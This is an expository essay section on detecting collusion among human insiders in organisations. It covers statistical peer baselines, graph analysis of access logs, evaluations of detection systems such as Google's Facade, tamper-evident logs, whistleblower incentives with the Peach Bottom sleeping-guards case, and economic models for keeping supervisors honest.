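The usual method compares each employee with a baseline, a statistical picture of normal activity. An employee who normally opens 20 files a day and suddenly opens 60 stands out against his own past. If colleagues in the same job still open 20, he also stands out against them. Comparison with colleagues can also catch someone who has been stealing since his first day, whose own records include no honest period for comparison.

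Peer comparison quickly becomes less effective when the peers take part in the misuse. Many systems measure how unusual someone is in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in the group usually differ. Suppose a share *q* of a team is stealing files, and each thief opens the same large number while everyone else opens the same small number. Each thief is then √((1 − *q*)/*q*) standard deviations above the team average. This score does not depend on the size of the theft, because larger thefts raise the average and the standard deviation together.

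| Thieves in a team of ten | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.8 |

An alarm set at three standard deviations would barely catch one thief in a team of ten and would miss two, however much they took. Differences among the honest staff would make the thieves even harder to detect. Comparing people with the median, the middle value for the team, works better until about half the team is stealing. If six of the ten open 60 files each, the median is 60, and the four honest employees look unusual.

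Comparing employees with their own past behaviour does not help if the misuse began before the records did, or grew slowly. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested how much past misuse a detection system can tolerate in the data it learns from. They used Facade, which Google has run since 2018 to look for insiders, and added copies of events from staged attacks to its training data as if they were normal work. With up to four copies of each event, Facade could still find some of the attacks when analysts reviewed only one event in 100,000. With 256 copies or more, it did worse than picking events at random.

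Facade uses a more refined peer comparison than counting files. It describes each employee by the people they meet, review code with, or share a manager or budget with, and each file by the people who have opened it before. An access looks suspicious when these two sets of people have little in common. In theory, the ranking follows the ratio P(*a*, *c*) / (P(*a*) × P(*c*)), with the lowest ratios being the most suspicious. The ratio compares how often this kind of employee uses this kind of file with how often that would happen by chance.

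Google's engineers also added a filter that discards an alert if enough similar colleagues opened similar things at about the same time, since they probably shared a business reason. Kantchelian and colleagues call this safe on the assumption that corrupting several people is much harder than corrupting one. The assumption is false for a private network of insiders within one team, and the filter could remove the alerts they set off.

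For requests to internal websites and services, the filter cut the false-alarm rate among the most suspicious entries on the list by a factor of more than 20, so dropping it entirely would produce many more false alarms. For documents, it made no noticeable difference, so an employer worried about collusion could switch it off for sensitive documents with little effect on false alarms.

### Building a graph of relationships

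Relationship analysis examines connections between people instead of each person separately. An analyst builds a graph in which each person, file and request is a point, and lines join people to the files they opened and the requests they made or approved. The analyst then looks for pairs or groups who opened the same unusual files, approve one another's requests too often, or act at the same times.

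Suppose that six administrators work at a power plant and that the records show who opened five files.

| File | Opened by |
|---|---|
| Staff handbook | All six |
| Shift rota | All six |
| Visitor list | Carl, Dina, Emil, Fay |
| Alarm test results | Ana, Ben, Carl |
| Vault plan | Ana, Ben |

A plain count of shared files barely separates Ana and Ben, who share four, from Carl and Dina, who share three. It counts the staff handbook as much as the vault plan, though two people who have both opened the handbook have little in common. A better score gives each shared file a weight of 1/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of people who opened it. The handbook then adds 0.2 to a pair's score and the vault plan adds 1. Ana and Ben score 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.9, and no other pair scores more than 0.9.

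The approvals also look odd. Ana made ten requests that any of her five colleagues could have approved, and Ben approved seven. If approvers came forward at random, Ben would approve about two on average, and the chance of his approving seven or more would be 0.09%. Ana and Ben also each opened the vault plan on three of the last 20 shifts, and they were the same three shifts. If each had chosen three shifts at random, the chance of all three matching would be 1 in 1,140.

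The rota then shows that Ana, Ben and Carl work nights and the others work days. Only two colleagues are available to approve Ana's requests, so Ben would approve five of the ten on average, and the chance of his approving seven or more rises to 17%. The alarm tests take place at night, which explains that shared file too. Only the vault plan still needs an explanation. If the work orders show a vault inspection on those three nights, Ana and Ben were probably doing their jobs. If not, an investigator can ask them specifically about the vault plan.

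The calculations were correct, but the assumption that all colleagues were equally likely to approve was wrong. Software that searches the records of thousands of employees makes the same mistake when it lacks the rota, the project list or the work orders.

### Tests on groups and tests on individuals

Few published tests deal with collusion directly. In *Detecting collaborative insider attacks in information systems*, Viet, Panda and Hu (2012) proposed an algorithm for detecting two or more insiders working together to compromise data. It uses the probability that users' accesses are related and the distance between a transaction and the data it touches. They tested it only by simulation.

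Hospital records have provided more realistic data. You Chen and Bradley Malin built a network of relationships between users from a medical centre's access logs, and later researchers cite their method as a way to find colluders. However, the method assumes that ordinary staff form communities and treats a user who belongs to none as suspicious. It could therefore miss a ring whose members always open the same records, because they would form a community of their own.

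A graph can leave out relationships between people. In *A Graph Based Framework for Malicious Insider Threat Detection*, Gamachchi, Sun and Boztaş (2017) linked users to the computers they used, then scored how unusual each user was. They excluded email between users because it would have changed the graph's structure. Their method can show that two people used the same machine, but it ranks individuals, not pairs.

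The Oxford system, CITD, also ranks individuals by comparing them with their own past and with others in the same role. In *Validating an insider threat detection system*, Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues ran it on file records from a multinational with 16,000 employees, one of whom had already admitted to misuse. Over two months it produced 129,797 alerts about 4,129 people. None of the guilty employee's alerts was in the most severe class, but he was the only person to set off twelve different alerts in one day. About 95% of the people with alerts had no more than 3.5 a day. If four colluders had divided his activity so that each set off three alerts, all four would have fallen within the normal range. The researchers left collusion to future work.

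Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2022), in *Insider-threat detection*, then tried the system in three more multinationals. None kept a structured record of employees' positions, so the researchers had to assign everyone the same role, and the peer comparison found nothing of interest. One company had staged eight insider cases, and the system found one. The other seven were either missing from the data the company supplied or happened during the period the system used to learn what was normal. This is weak evidence about the system's accuracy, but it shows how easily a company can fail to give its detection system the records it needs.

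Erola and colleagues considered roughly 300 alerts a day reasonable for a company with more than 20,000 employees. If each alert took fifteen minutes to check, that would occupy about ten analysts full time. A trial at one company produced 3,713 alerts a day, partly because the researchers were testing many kinds of alert.

Facade needed far fewer checks. In a two-week test, fifteen Google employees looked for sensitive information outside their normal work, and the organisers encouraged them to collaborate. Analysts reviewing ten people a day in a company of more than 100,000 would have found three or four of the fifteen, assuming they recognised every attacker they reviewed. The main results don't separate attackers who worked together from those who worked alone. The test also didn't cover networks whose members misuse files they handle every day, which Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade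 cannot detect.

### Results from simulated companies

Most of the high scores in this field come from tests on the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University produced with ExactData. It consists of computer-generated logs from an imaginary company. *Bridging the Gap*, by Glasser and Lindauer, explains that researchers needed artificial data because suitable real data is hard to obtain.

In the CERT releases that most studies use, each scripted attacker acts alone. One copies files to a USB drive before leaving for a competitor. Another, an administrator, steals his supervisor's password and sends an alarming email in the supervisor's name. A model could therefore get a perfect score on this data and still be useless for detecting a private network of colluding insiders.

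The data also makes false alarms look rarer than they are. Its makers generated innocent behaviour by random sampling, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that real employees are much less predictable. The proportion of malicious users also affects how many alerts are correct. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025), in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, trained a model on normal activity and flagged users whose activity it reconstructed poorly. In their combined test, it caught 99.4% of the malicious users and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the innocent ones. But 174 of the 384 people in that test were malicious, while one full CERT release has five malicious users among 4,000. At the same error rates, the model would flag the five malicious users in that release and about 228 innocent ones, so only about 2% of its alerts would be correct.

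Reported results for other recent models vary widely. *A Survey of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that one graph-based model detected 97.3% of malicious activity on a CERT release, and that 97.9% of its alerts were correct. The survey calls for standard tests before anyone compares such claims. On a different release, two models in *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) detected 75% and 80%, with false-positive rates of 14% and 15%. The model in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) cut false alarms from about 80 a day to about 6. It was also tested on CERT data, which the paper wrongly describes as coming from a real enterprise. That release simulates 1,000 employees, so the same rate would mean about 63 false alarms a day in an organisation of 10,000.

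| Study | Data | Caught | False alarms | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantchelian and colleagues | Google's own logs | 3 or 4 of 15 staged attackers | Up to 10 reviews a day | Allowed, not scored separately |
| Agrafiotis and colleagues | One company's file logs | The one known insider | Most of 129,797 alerts, presumably | Left to future work |
| Erola and colleagues | Three companies' logs | 1 of 8 staged cases | Most of 356 to 3,713 alerts a day, presumably | Not tested separately |
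| Elbasheer and Akinfaderin | CERT | 99.4% of malicious users | 5.7% of innocent users | None in the data |
| *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* | CERT | 75–80% | 14–15% | None in the data |

In *Chimera*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to make better artificial data by having language models play the staff of three 20-person organisations for a simulated month. Five security experts rated samples for realism on a scale of 1 to 5, giving CERT an average of 1.78 and the new data 4.20. Four detection models scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on CERT and between 0.69 and 0.82 on the new data, using a measure that combines detection and precision and has a maximum of 1. Models trained on CERT often flagged nearly everything in other datasets as an attack.

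The new data includes some collusion, since one of its 15 attacks begins with an insider recruiting colleagues to obtain access or passwords. But the published scores combine all the attacks, and about a fifth of the log entries belong to attacks, a far higher share than in any real organisation. It is therefore still unknown how well any of these models would detect a colluding group.

### Fifty million pairs

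An organisation of 10,000 people contains 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs, or about 50 million. If a test wrongly flags only 0.01% of innocent pairs, it produces about 5,000 false leads. If ten pairs are colluding and the test catches eight of them, about one lead in 626 is genuine. An investigator who checked one lead each working day would need more than 20 years to check them all.

Half the leads would be genuine only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent pair in six million. In Facade's best result, analysts could have found the most suspicious of 980 staged events by reviewing three events in a million. That rate is for single events, not pairs, but it is still nearly 20 times too high. Searching for groups of three is harder, because 10,000 people form about 167 billion such groups.

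False leads also come in clusters. If 30 people join a secret project, they may all start opening unusual files at unusual hours, and all 435 pairs among them will look suspicious. An analyst should treat these pairs as a single lead, with the project as the likely explanation.

Investigators can reduce the number of false leads by searching fewer pairs. If 200 of the 10,000 employees have privileged access, they form 19,900 pairs, and the same test would give about two false leads. An investigator who already has good evidence against one person needs to check only that person's 9,999 possible partners, which would give about one false lead. Warning signs known to other units can shorten the list further. Investigators at Malmstrom and F.E. Warren started with one or two suspects and followed their contacts.

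A narrow search misses pairs outside the chosen group, such as two clerks with access to something valuable that nobody has classed as sensitive. It still seems a better use of investigators' time than working through 5,000 leads, which they will soon stop reading.

### The TSMC case

Monitoring can expose several insiders when it focuses on something valuable. In August 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, said that routine monitoring had revealed unauthorised activity and possible leaks of trade secrets. It disciplined the employees involved and began legal proceedings. Later that month, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted three former employees. They alleged that one had left to work for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking equipment, and then asked engineers still at TSMC for confidential information about its most advanced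 manufacturing process, known as 2-nanometre.

The case supports close monitoring of the most valuable files more strongly than it supports relationship analysis, because each engineer's use of the files may have looked odd on its own. The alleged organiser no longer worked at TSMC, so a graph of current employees would have left him out, although a record of who had once worked together could have linked him to the engineers. Outsiders cannot judge the monitoring's accuracy without knowing how many innocent employees it also flagged.

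### ByLock and guilt by association

Investigators who use graphs can easily treat a connection as proof of membership. Turkish courts did this on a large scale when they treated use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, as proof that someone belonged to the cleric Fethullah Gülen's movement. The government blamed Gülen's followers for the attempted coup of July 2016. The courts classed the movement as an armed terrorist organisation and held that it had developed ByLock for its members. The authorities identified about 100,000 users.

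In 2017, a court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, to more than six years in prison for belonging to the organisation. The decisive evidence was that he had used ByLock. The courts also relied on his account at a bank linked to the movement and his membership of a trade union and an association, both lawful at the time.

In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*, decided in September 2023, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found three violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. Turkish law required proof that a member knew the organisation's aims and intended to belong to it. The Turkish courts treated use of the ByLock app as almost automatic proof of this, and so punished Yalçınkaya without establishing the offence as the law defined it. The trial was also unfair, because he never received the raw ByLock data or a proper chance to challenge it. The courts also violated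 his freedom of association by using his union and association membership against him.

The Court accepted that using ByLock could suggest some connection with the movement, and that electronic evidence can be important in fighting organised crime. But it objected to how much the Turkish courts had inferred from the app's use. About 8,500 similar applications were pending at Strasbourg when it ruled.

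Some of the alleged users had not chosen to connect. In December 2017 Ankara's chief prosecutor announced that other apps had connected 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their owners' knowledge. Even an accurate connection log therefore does not show that a phone's owner chose to connect.

The judgment concerns criminal convictions, so it does not determine when an employer may investigate or dismiss someone. But employers can make the same mistake, for instance by assuming that everyone in a chat group used by a private network belongs to that network. Before accusing someone, an investigator needs evidence of what that person knew and did, such as a false approval or a message discussing the plan. The accused should be able to see the underlying records and explain them, as Ana and Ben could in the power plant example.

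### Logs that administrators cannot rewrite

All these methods depend on accurate records. An administrator who can edit the logs can delete the entries for his own accesses or add a false entry to incriminate a colleague. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible.

The usual design relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different fingerprint. Each new entry in the log is combined with the fingerprint of the previous entry before the computer calculates the next one:

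*hₙ* = H(*entryₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*)

If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system must regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone he doesn't control. If it does this every hour, he can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last fingerprint was sent. If the fingerprints are arranged in a tree, an auditor can check that one entry belongs to a log of a million using about 20 fingerprints, without reading the other entries. This limits how much private information the auditor sees.

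Fingerprints can prove that someone changed or deleted an entry, but they cannot restore the original. The organisation also needs a full copy on a system that the administrators cannot reach, with each entry sent there as the event happens. Numbering the entries and sending a regular signal when nothing is happening would help reveal gaps. If the people who keep the copy collude with the administrators, they could replace both versions, but the replacements would not match the fingerprints held elsewhere.

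A log cannot correct an entry that was false when someone made it. If Ben approves a request he knows is dishonest, a tamper-evident log will preserve the approval. The log also will not contain what he and Ana said to each other in person, so an employer may still depend on someone who overheard them.

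## Getting members and bystanders to report

Colleagues often notice misuse that the records don't show. In ACFE's latest study, 43% of the frauds were detected through tips, nearly three times as many as through internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Confessions exposed about 1%, which suggests that people who commit fraud seldom come forward unprompted.

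Tips also tend to come late. Frauds exposed by a tip had already run for a median of 12 months, compared with 6 or 7 months for those caught by surveillance or automated monitoring. Organisations with a formal reporting channel, such as a hotline, had a median loss of $100,000 and detected frauds after 11 months, versus $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Employers that set up hotlines may have better controls in general, so the hotline probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

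### What co-workers notice

Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had worried supervisors or co-workers before they attacked. That figure comes from 30 cases, which the researchers chose because the files had enough detail. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* covers a fuller set of 49 cases. The insider's behaviour had concerned somebody in 80% of them, and people at work had noticed it in 97% of those, or about 78% of all cases.

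Much of this behaviour, such as lateness, arguments and poor work, is also common among innocent employees. Stronger evidence was less common. In 31% of cases, other people knew something about the insider's plans or activities, and in about one in five cases, co-workers did. All 49 cases ended in an attack, so they cannot show how many attacks timely reports have prevented.

Bunn and Sagan also repeat the claim that employers ignored the signs. But in the larger study, the worrying behaviour had consequences in 74% of the cases where somebody noticed it. Some employers may have disciplined difficult employees without seeing them as security risks.

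### Why colleagues say nothing

Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, doing maintenance and carrying supplies. He could enter them without an escort, except for their vital areas. According to Bunn and Sagan, he called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and told some members of his union, "We are brothers in the union, but if a holy war comes, look out." The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported him. Yemeni authorities arrested him in March 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

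Mobley's co-workers may have thought he was joking, or not wanted to endanger his job over his opinions. A rule to report "suspicious behaviour" leaves each worker to decide what counts, and anyone who is unsure can avoid trouble by doing nothing.

Bunn and Sagan describe similar pressures on Nidal Hasan's superiors before the Fort Hood shooting. Removing an officer took a lot of time, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. They also knew that he would soon move to another base. Soldiers used the phrase "packaged for export" for giving a poor performer good reviews so that another command would take him.

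### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In March 2007 the NRC's inspectors at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, received a letter about guards sleeping on duty. A former security manager for Wackenhut, the contractor that guarded the plant for its owner, Exelon, wrote it on behalf of guards who feared retaliation if they spoke up themselves. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, he said that exhausted guards took naps of 10 minutes or more during their shifts, and that colleagues woke them to answer radio checks. Exelon relied on these checks to confirm that each guard was alert, but if the letter was right, a guard could sleep between checks and still pass them as long as a colleague nearby was awake.

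The NRC's regional office doubted the letter. An engineer thought it contradicted itself, because the writer said that colleagues had seen guards asleep in the watchtowers but also that sleeping guards lay out of sight. Both could be true on different occasions. Staff also noted that nobody had substantiated earlier complaints like this one. But the writer had explained that guards kept quiet when questioned. If guards deny sleeping on duty whether or not they do it, their denials are not evidence either way.

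The office asked Exelon to investigate but did not pass on the claim that guards woke one another, or the writer's suggestion to watch the ready room, where guards waited between posts. Exelon's two investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards and never visited the ready room. They reported that they could not substantiate the complaints, and the NRC closed the file on 22 August.

Meanwhile, a serving guard had filmed his colleagues on four occasions between March and August. His video showed ten inattentive guards from one team in the ready room. Exelon had interviewed nobody from that team because its shift was off duty at the time. Nineteen days after the NRC closed the file, a television reporter told the agency he had the video. Even then, guards told NRC inspectors they knew of no inattentive colleagues.

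Under NRC guidance, the agency should not refer complaints about a plant's managers to the plant's owner. The Inspector General found that two of the three complaints in the letter were about managers. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called the practice "an inherent conflict of interest". The NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) concluded that the office had followed its process for two of the three complaints and that more probing might not have changed the result.

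The guards' continued denials support the review team's view as far as interviews go, but a different method might have worked better. A supervisor could not easily surprise anyone in the ready room, because it was locked and a file cabinet blocked the view from outside. However, the letter had suggested installing cameras.

### What a member weighs up

Bystanders who report misuse risk retaliation, including peer enforcement in some groups. Members of a private network who report also risk punishment for their own part in the misuse.

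Suppose a member values staying in the group at 10 units, punishment at −100, and retaliation for confessing at −20. Let *q* be the chance that somebody else exposes the group. If he stays silent, he can expect 10 − 100*q*, which is −90 even when exposure is certain. If he confesses and receives the full punishment, he ends up with −120, so he will never confess.

Leniency changes the comparison:

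| What happens to a member who confesses | Result for him | He confesses if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Full punishment and retaliation | −120 | Never |
| Half the punishment, and retaliation | −70 | 80% |
| No punishment, but retaliation | −20 | 30% |
| No punishment, and protection that cuts retaliation to 5 | −5 | 15% |

If only the first person to confess escapes punishment, members also have to worry about one another. Suppose that outsiders have a 10% chance of exposing the group. A member who trusts everyone else will stay silent even if confessing would spare him all punishment, because 10% is below the 30% threshold. But in a group of two, he does better to confess if he thinks his partner has more than about a 22% chance of confessing, provided he can do so first. In a group of five, the other four each need only about a 6% chance of confessing to give him the same reason to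 confess.

A member may therefore confess because he fears that others will, even if none of them had planned to. Larger groups and groups whose members don't know one another well are more vulnerable to this. Old friends who trust each other may be unaffected.

A bystander has less to confess than a member, but may also have broken a rule. Some of the guards who woke their colleagues at Peach Bottom felt they had become part of a cover-up. An employer can make reporting easier by promising in advance not to punish bystanders for minor breaches they reveal when they report something serious.

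### Evidence from price-fixing cartels

Competition authorities have tried on a large scale to get members of a conspiracy to report it. In 1993 the US Department of Justice changed its leniency programme so that the first company to report a price-fixing cartel would automatically escape prosecution if no investigation had begun. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller studied about twenty years of American cartel cases. Discoveries rose after the change, then fell below their level before it. Miller interpreted this to mean that leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged companies from forming new ones.

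This evidence is indirect because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. Discoveries would also fall if cartels became better at hiding. Other tests have given mixed results. *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (Steffen Brenner, 2009) found that leniency sped up investigations but found no clear sign that it made cartels less stable. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Maria Bigoni and colleagues, 2012), leniency discouraged participants from forming cartels but made the surviving ones more stable.

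A security organisation can usually promise less leniency than a competition authority. It can agree not to dismiss someone, but only prosecutors can decide not to charge him. At F.E. Warren, Kyle Morrison still went to jail after becoming an informant. An employer would also hesitate to let a confessed thief keep his security clearance, and without it he may lose his career. If losing the clearance leaves the member in the example 40 units worse off, he will confess only when the chance of exposure is above 70%, even with no other punishment.

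Secrecy law can also make it harder for an insider to find out what he would gain by confessing. A cartel executive can ask a lawyer, but someone who has misused secret material may not be allowed to describe it to a lawyer who lacks a clearance, so he may have to confess before he knows what he will get in return. An employer could reduce this problem by giving staff access to independent lawyers who already have clearances, and by agreeing standard terms with prosecutors beforehand.

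Leniency can also reward an organiser who recruits several colleagues, takes most of the profit and then reports them. The American programme refuses automatic leniency to a company that led a cartel or forced others to join. A similar rule for insiders would be sensible, though investigators may find it hard to tell who led a group of friends.

### Acting without a report

An investigation can expose an informant even if nobody names him. Suppose only one storekeeper could have seen a supervisor stealing. If investigators inspect the storeroom only when somebody complains, the supervisor will know as soon as they arrive that the storekeeper complained. The storekeeper can foresee this and will probably not report the theft.

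In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel conclude that investigators must sometimes act without a report, and sometimes hold back when they have one, so that their arrival reveals less about who spoke. This also weakens the threat of retaliation. A supervisor who punishes the storekeeper after every inspection will sometimes punish him when he has said nothing, so staying silent protects him less.

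Suppose the supervisor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the storekeeper will report him. The table shows how confident he should be after an inspection.

| Chance of inspection after a report | Chance of inspection without one | Supervisor's confidence that the storekeeper reported him |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 71% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% |

The last two rows have the same result because only the ratio between the two chances matters. An organisation with few investigators can protect informants by inspecting less often in both situations, but it will leave 40% of reports without an inspection. That is unacceptable if a report concerns an imminent attack or missing nuclear material. For slower misuse, such as repeated small thefts, investigators could let a report wait for the next random inspection.

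The NRC had a chance to do something similar at Peach Bottom. On 30 April 2007, the day it referred the letter to Exelon, its inspectors began a routine security inspection of the plant. They could have looked into the complaints without revealing that anyone had made them. Nobody changed the inspection to cover the letter, although two of the three inspectors the review team later interviewed had known about the letter.

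Some experimental evidence supports hiding who complained. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Laura Boudreau and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by telephone. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that the worker had made one. Reports of physical and sexual harassment rose several-fold. The effect could be smaller for insider misuse, because a victim of harassment may want it to stop, whereas a colleague who sees a theft may have no personal reason to report it.

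### Mistaken and malicious reports

Making reporting easier also makes false accusations easier. In the earlier example, ten of 10,000 employees were misusing their access. Suppose that in a year colleagues report three of those ten and, through error or malice, one in 200 of the innocent employees. Investigators then receive reports about roughly 53 people, of whom only about 6% are guilty.

If a second colleague is as likely as the first to report each person, and decides independently, about 78% of the people both report will be guilty. But members of a private network could agree to accuse an honest colleague who has become suspicious of them. An investigator should therefore ask what each accuser saw directly and compare their accounts with records that neither accuser controls.

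An employer can punish deliberate lies without punishing honest mistakes. It should also be careful about judging informants by their past reports. The engineer who reviewed the Peach Bottom letter admitted that he may have taken it less seriously because the writer had raised unsubstantiated concerns before. An unconfirmed complaint may still be true, especially if the inquiry relied on people with a reason to deny it.

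### Anonymous channels for cleared staff

About 14% of the tips in the ACFE data were anonymous. Staff with security clearances have more trouble reporting anonymously. They can't type secrets into a public web form, and a classified network may record who sent a message. The details of a report may also identify its author if only three people were present at the events it describes.

The guard at Peach Bottom had lost his anonymity within about a week of the reporter's call. When Exelon questioned its guards, several named him as the colleague they believed had made the video. He ended his own interview and refused to answer more questions unless the NRC was present.

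Staff can report more safely to a cleared office outside their own chain of command. In their first message, they need only name the records or room to examine, leaving out details that would reveal who they are. Staff also need a choice of recipients. In the ACFE study, whistleblowers who bypassed formal channels most often told their direct supervisor, but a supervisor may be involved in the misuse or have tolerated it.

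The office also needs a way to ask informants questions. The former manager at Peach Bottom had asked the NRC not to contact him. NRC staff cited this in a note as a reason to close the case, and the regional office never contacted him. He later told the Inspector General that he could have named guards who would have confirmed his account. His lawyer had asked the agency in 2006 to send future messages through the lawyer's office, so the NRC might have been able to reach him that way. A mailbox that opens with a case number and password would let an informant answer questions without giving a name.

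### How reporting affects trust

Like pooling staff records, asking staff to report lateness, arguments and personal troubles has the drawback that most of the people it covers are innocent. It may also stop colleagues from confiding in one another or admitting mistakes.

Punishing people for such behaviour can also make matters worse. In the U.S. Secret Service and CERT study, 85% of the saboteurs already held a grievance, and a particular event or series of events triggered 92% of the attacks. Dismissals, disputes and demotions were common triggers. Most people who lose a job or a promotion never sabotage anything, but an employer that disciplines staff for every worrying sign may create a few of the grievances that can lead to sabotage. It would do better to ask staff to report specific acts, such as a false signature or an unlocked vault, and to offer help with personal problems through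 a separate office.

Bunn and Sagan argue that unhappy employees are more likely to become threats and less likely to report odd behaviour. They recommend complaint procedures that visibly lead to action. But a visible response can discourage reporting if it is too broad. After the video came out, Exelon ended Wackenhut's contract and decided to employ its own guards. Guards elsewhere could have concluded that reporting one team might lead to a whole workforce losing its jobs.

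Part of the problem at Peach Bottom was the ready room. The former manager said he had told Exelon that conditions there made it hard to stay alert. In July 2007, before the reporter's call, Exelon moved the room to a place with better lighting and temperature control. Guards can complain about a room or a 12-hour shift without accusing a colleague, and an employer that acts on those complaints may find out sooner that guards are sleeping.

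## Checking supervisors, auditors and investigators

Reports, logs and second signatures stop misuse only if someone honest acts on them. A captured monitor is a supervisor, auditor or investigator who serves the people he is meant to watch. He can close a complaint, certify a false record or tell a private network of insiders which colleague complained. A captured monitor may be worse for an organisation than no monitor, because everyone assumes somebody is checking.

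### Outbidding a bribe

The standard economic model of this problem comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), which became a journal article in 1986. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, hires an agent to do some work and a supervisor to watch him. The agent has a secret that is worth money to him. In Tirole's version, his job is sometimes easier than it looks, and he earns more if the principal thinks it is hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the secret. He can't forge proof, but he can hide it and say he found nothing, and the agent may pay him to do so. Tirole concluded that coalitions of this kind can considerably reduce supervision and communication within an organisation.

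The principal can prevent the bribe by paying the supervisor at least as much for an honest report as the supervisor would receive for silence. If concealment is worth *T* to the agent, he will offer at most *T*. Only a share *k* of that reaches the supervisor, because secret payments are awkward to make and to spend. The reward must therefore be at least *k* × *T*. If concealment is worth $100,000 and 60% of any bribe gets through, the reward must be at least $60,000.

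Punishment lowers the reward the principal must offer. If a supervisor who hides proof has a 10% chance of being caught and would lose the equivalent of $400,000, the reward can fall to $20,000. The principal can also reduce *T*, for example by splitting a large contract so that each concealed act is worth less, or reduce *k* by checking supervisors' finances. These changes can interact. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort show in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* that the friction in side payments depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervision is and how much the supervisor dislikes risk.

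*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) points out that an agent may also pay the supervisor to stop looking. Suppose that looking costs the supervisor $5,000 in effort and has a 25% chance of producing proof. With a $60,000 reward for proof, looking earns him $10,000 on average. The agent would pay up to $25,000 to avoid the 25% risk, and $15,000 of that would reach the supervisor, so he does better by taking the bribe. The reward would have to rise to $80,000 to match it. If looking cost only $500 and worked 95% of the time, a reward of about $60,500 would be enough. This fits the paper's finding that the principal can ignore this kind of bribe when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

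Tirole's model assumes that nobody can forge proof, so it leaves out a danger of large rewards. In practice, a supervisor might exaggerate evidence to earn $60,000, or threaten to accuse an innocent employee who refuses to pay him. Rewards are therefore safer for evidence that someone else can check, such as a missing container, than for a supervisor's opinion of a colleague.

The model also leaves out friendship, fear and shared ideology. Vafai (2017) adds morals to it, but most versions assume the supervisor only compares sums of money. If protecting an old friend is worth $50,000 to him, the necessary reward rises from $60,000 to $110,000, which is more than the secret is worth to the agent. If he fears for his family or believes in the group's cause, even the largest realistic reward may not be enough. The formula works best when the bribe is the supervisor's only tie to the agent, but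 private networks usually grow out of existing ties.

### Planting violations to test the monitor

Where misuse is rare, a diligent monitor may find nothing for years and be indistinguishable from one who never checks. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser) gives the example of a division head who reports few violations of a company's code of conduct. This may be because the staff behave well or because the division head hardly checks.

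*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a way to tell diligent monitors from negligent ones. The organisation secretly asks a worker to break a rule now and then, and pays the monitor for reporting it. Because the organisation knows about these violations in advance, it can judge the monitor without watching him. The drawback is that conduct can come close to perfect but never reach it, since the organisation has to request some violations.

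Suppose each check costs the monitor $50 in effort and one check in 100 contains a planted violation. A monitor who always reports that all is well without looking earns no rewards. Looking costs an average of $5,000 per planted violation, so the reward for catching one must be at least that much to make looking worthwhile. The monitor could also report a violation every time without looking, but a fine of about $51 for each false alarm makes this unprofitable. If the principal plants violations half as often, the reward must double.

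Police forces run similar tests. An undercover officer may hand in a bag of cash as lost property so that internal investigators can check whether all of it reaches the property room. Most of these tests check whether an officer steals, not whether he reports someone else. Some are closer to Rahman's idea. For example, a tester may go to a police station to see whether the desk officer will record a complaint about a colleague. The tests also rely more on punishment than reward, since an officer who fails may lose his job and one who passes usually gets nothing.

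Forces can test officers chosen at random or those already under suspicion. In 1996 the consultancy KPMG reviewed the New York police department's random tests and found that they had exposed almost no corruption. Perhaps few officers were corrupt, or perhaps the corrupt ones recognised the tests. Random tests may still deter officers who would otherwise steal, but the number who fail doesn't measure how many were deterred. Testing suspects is a better use of money for catching corrupt officers, but it works only if somebody has suspected the right people.

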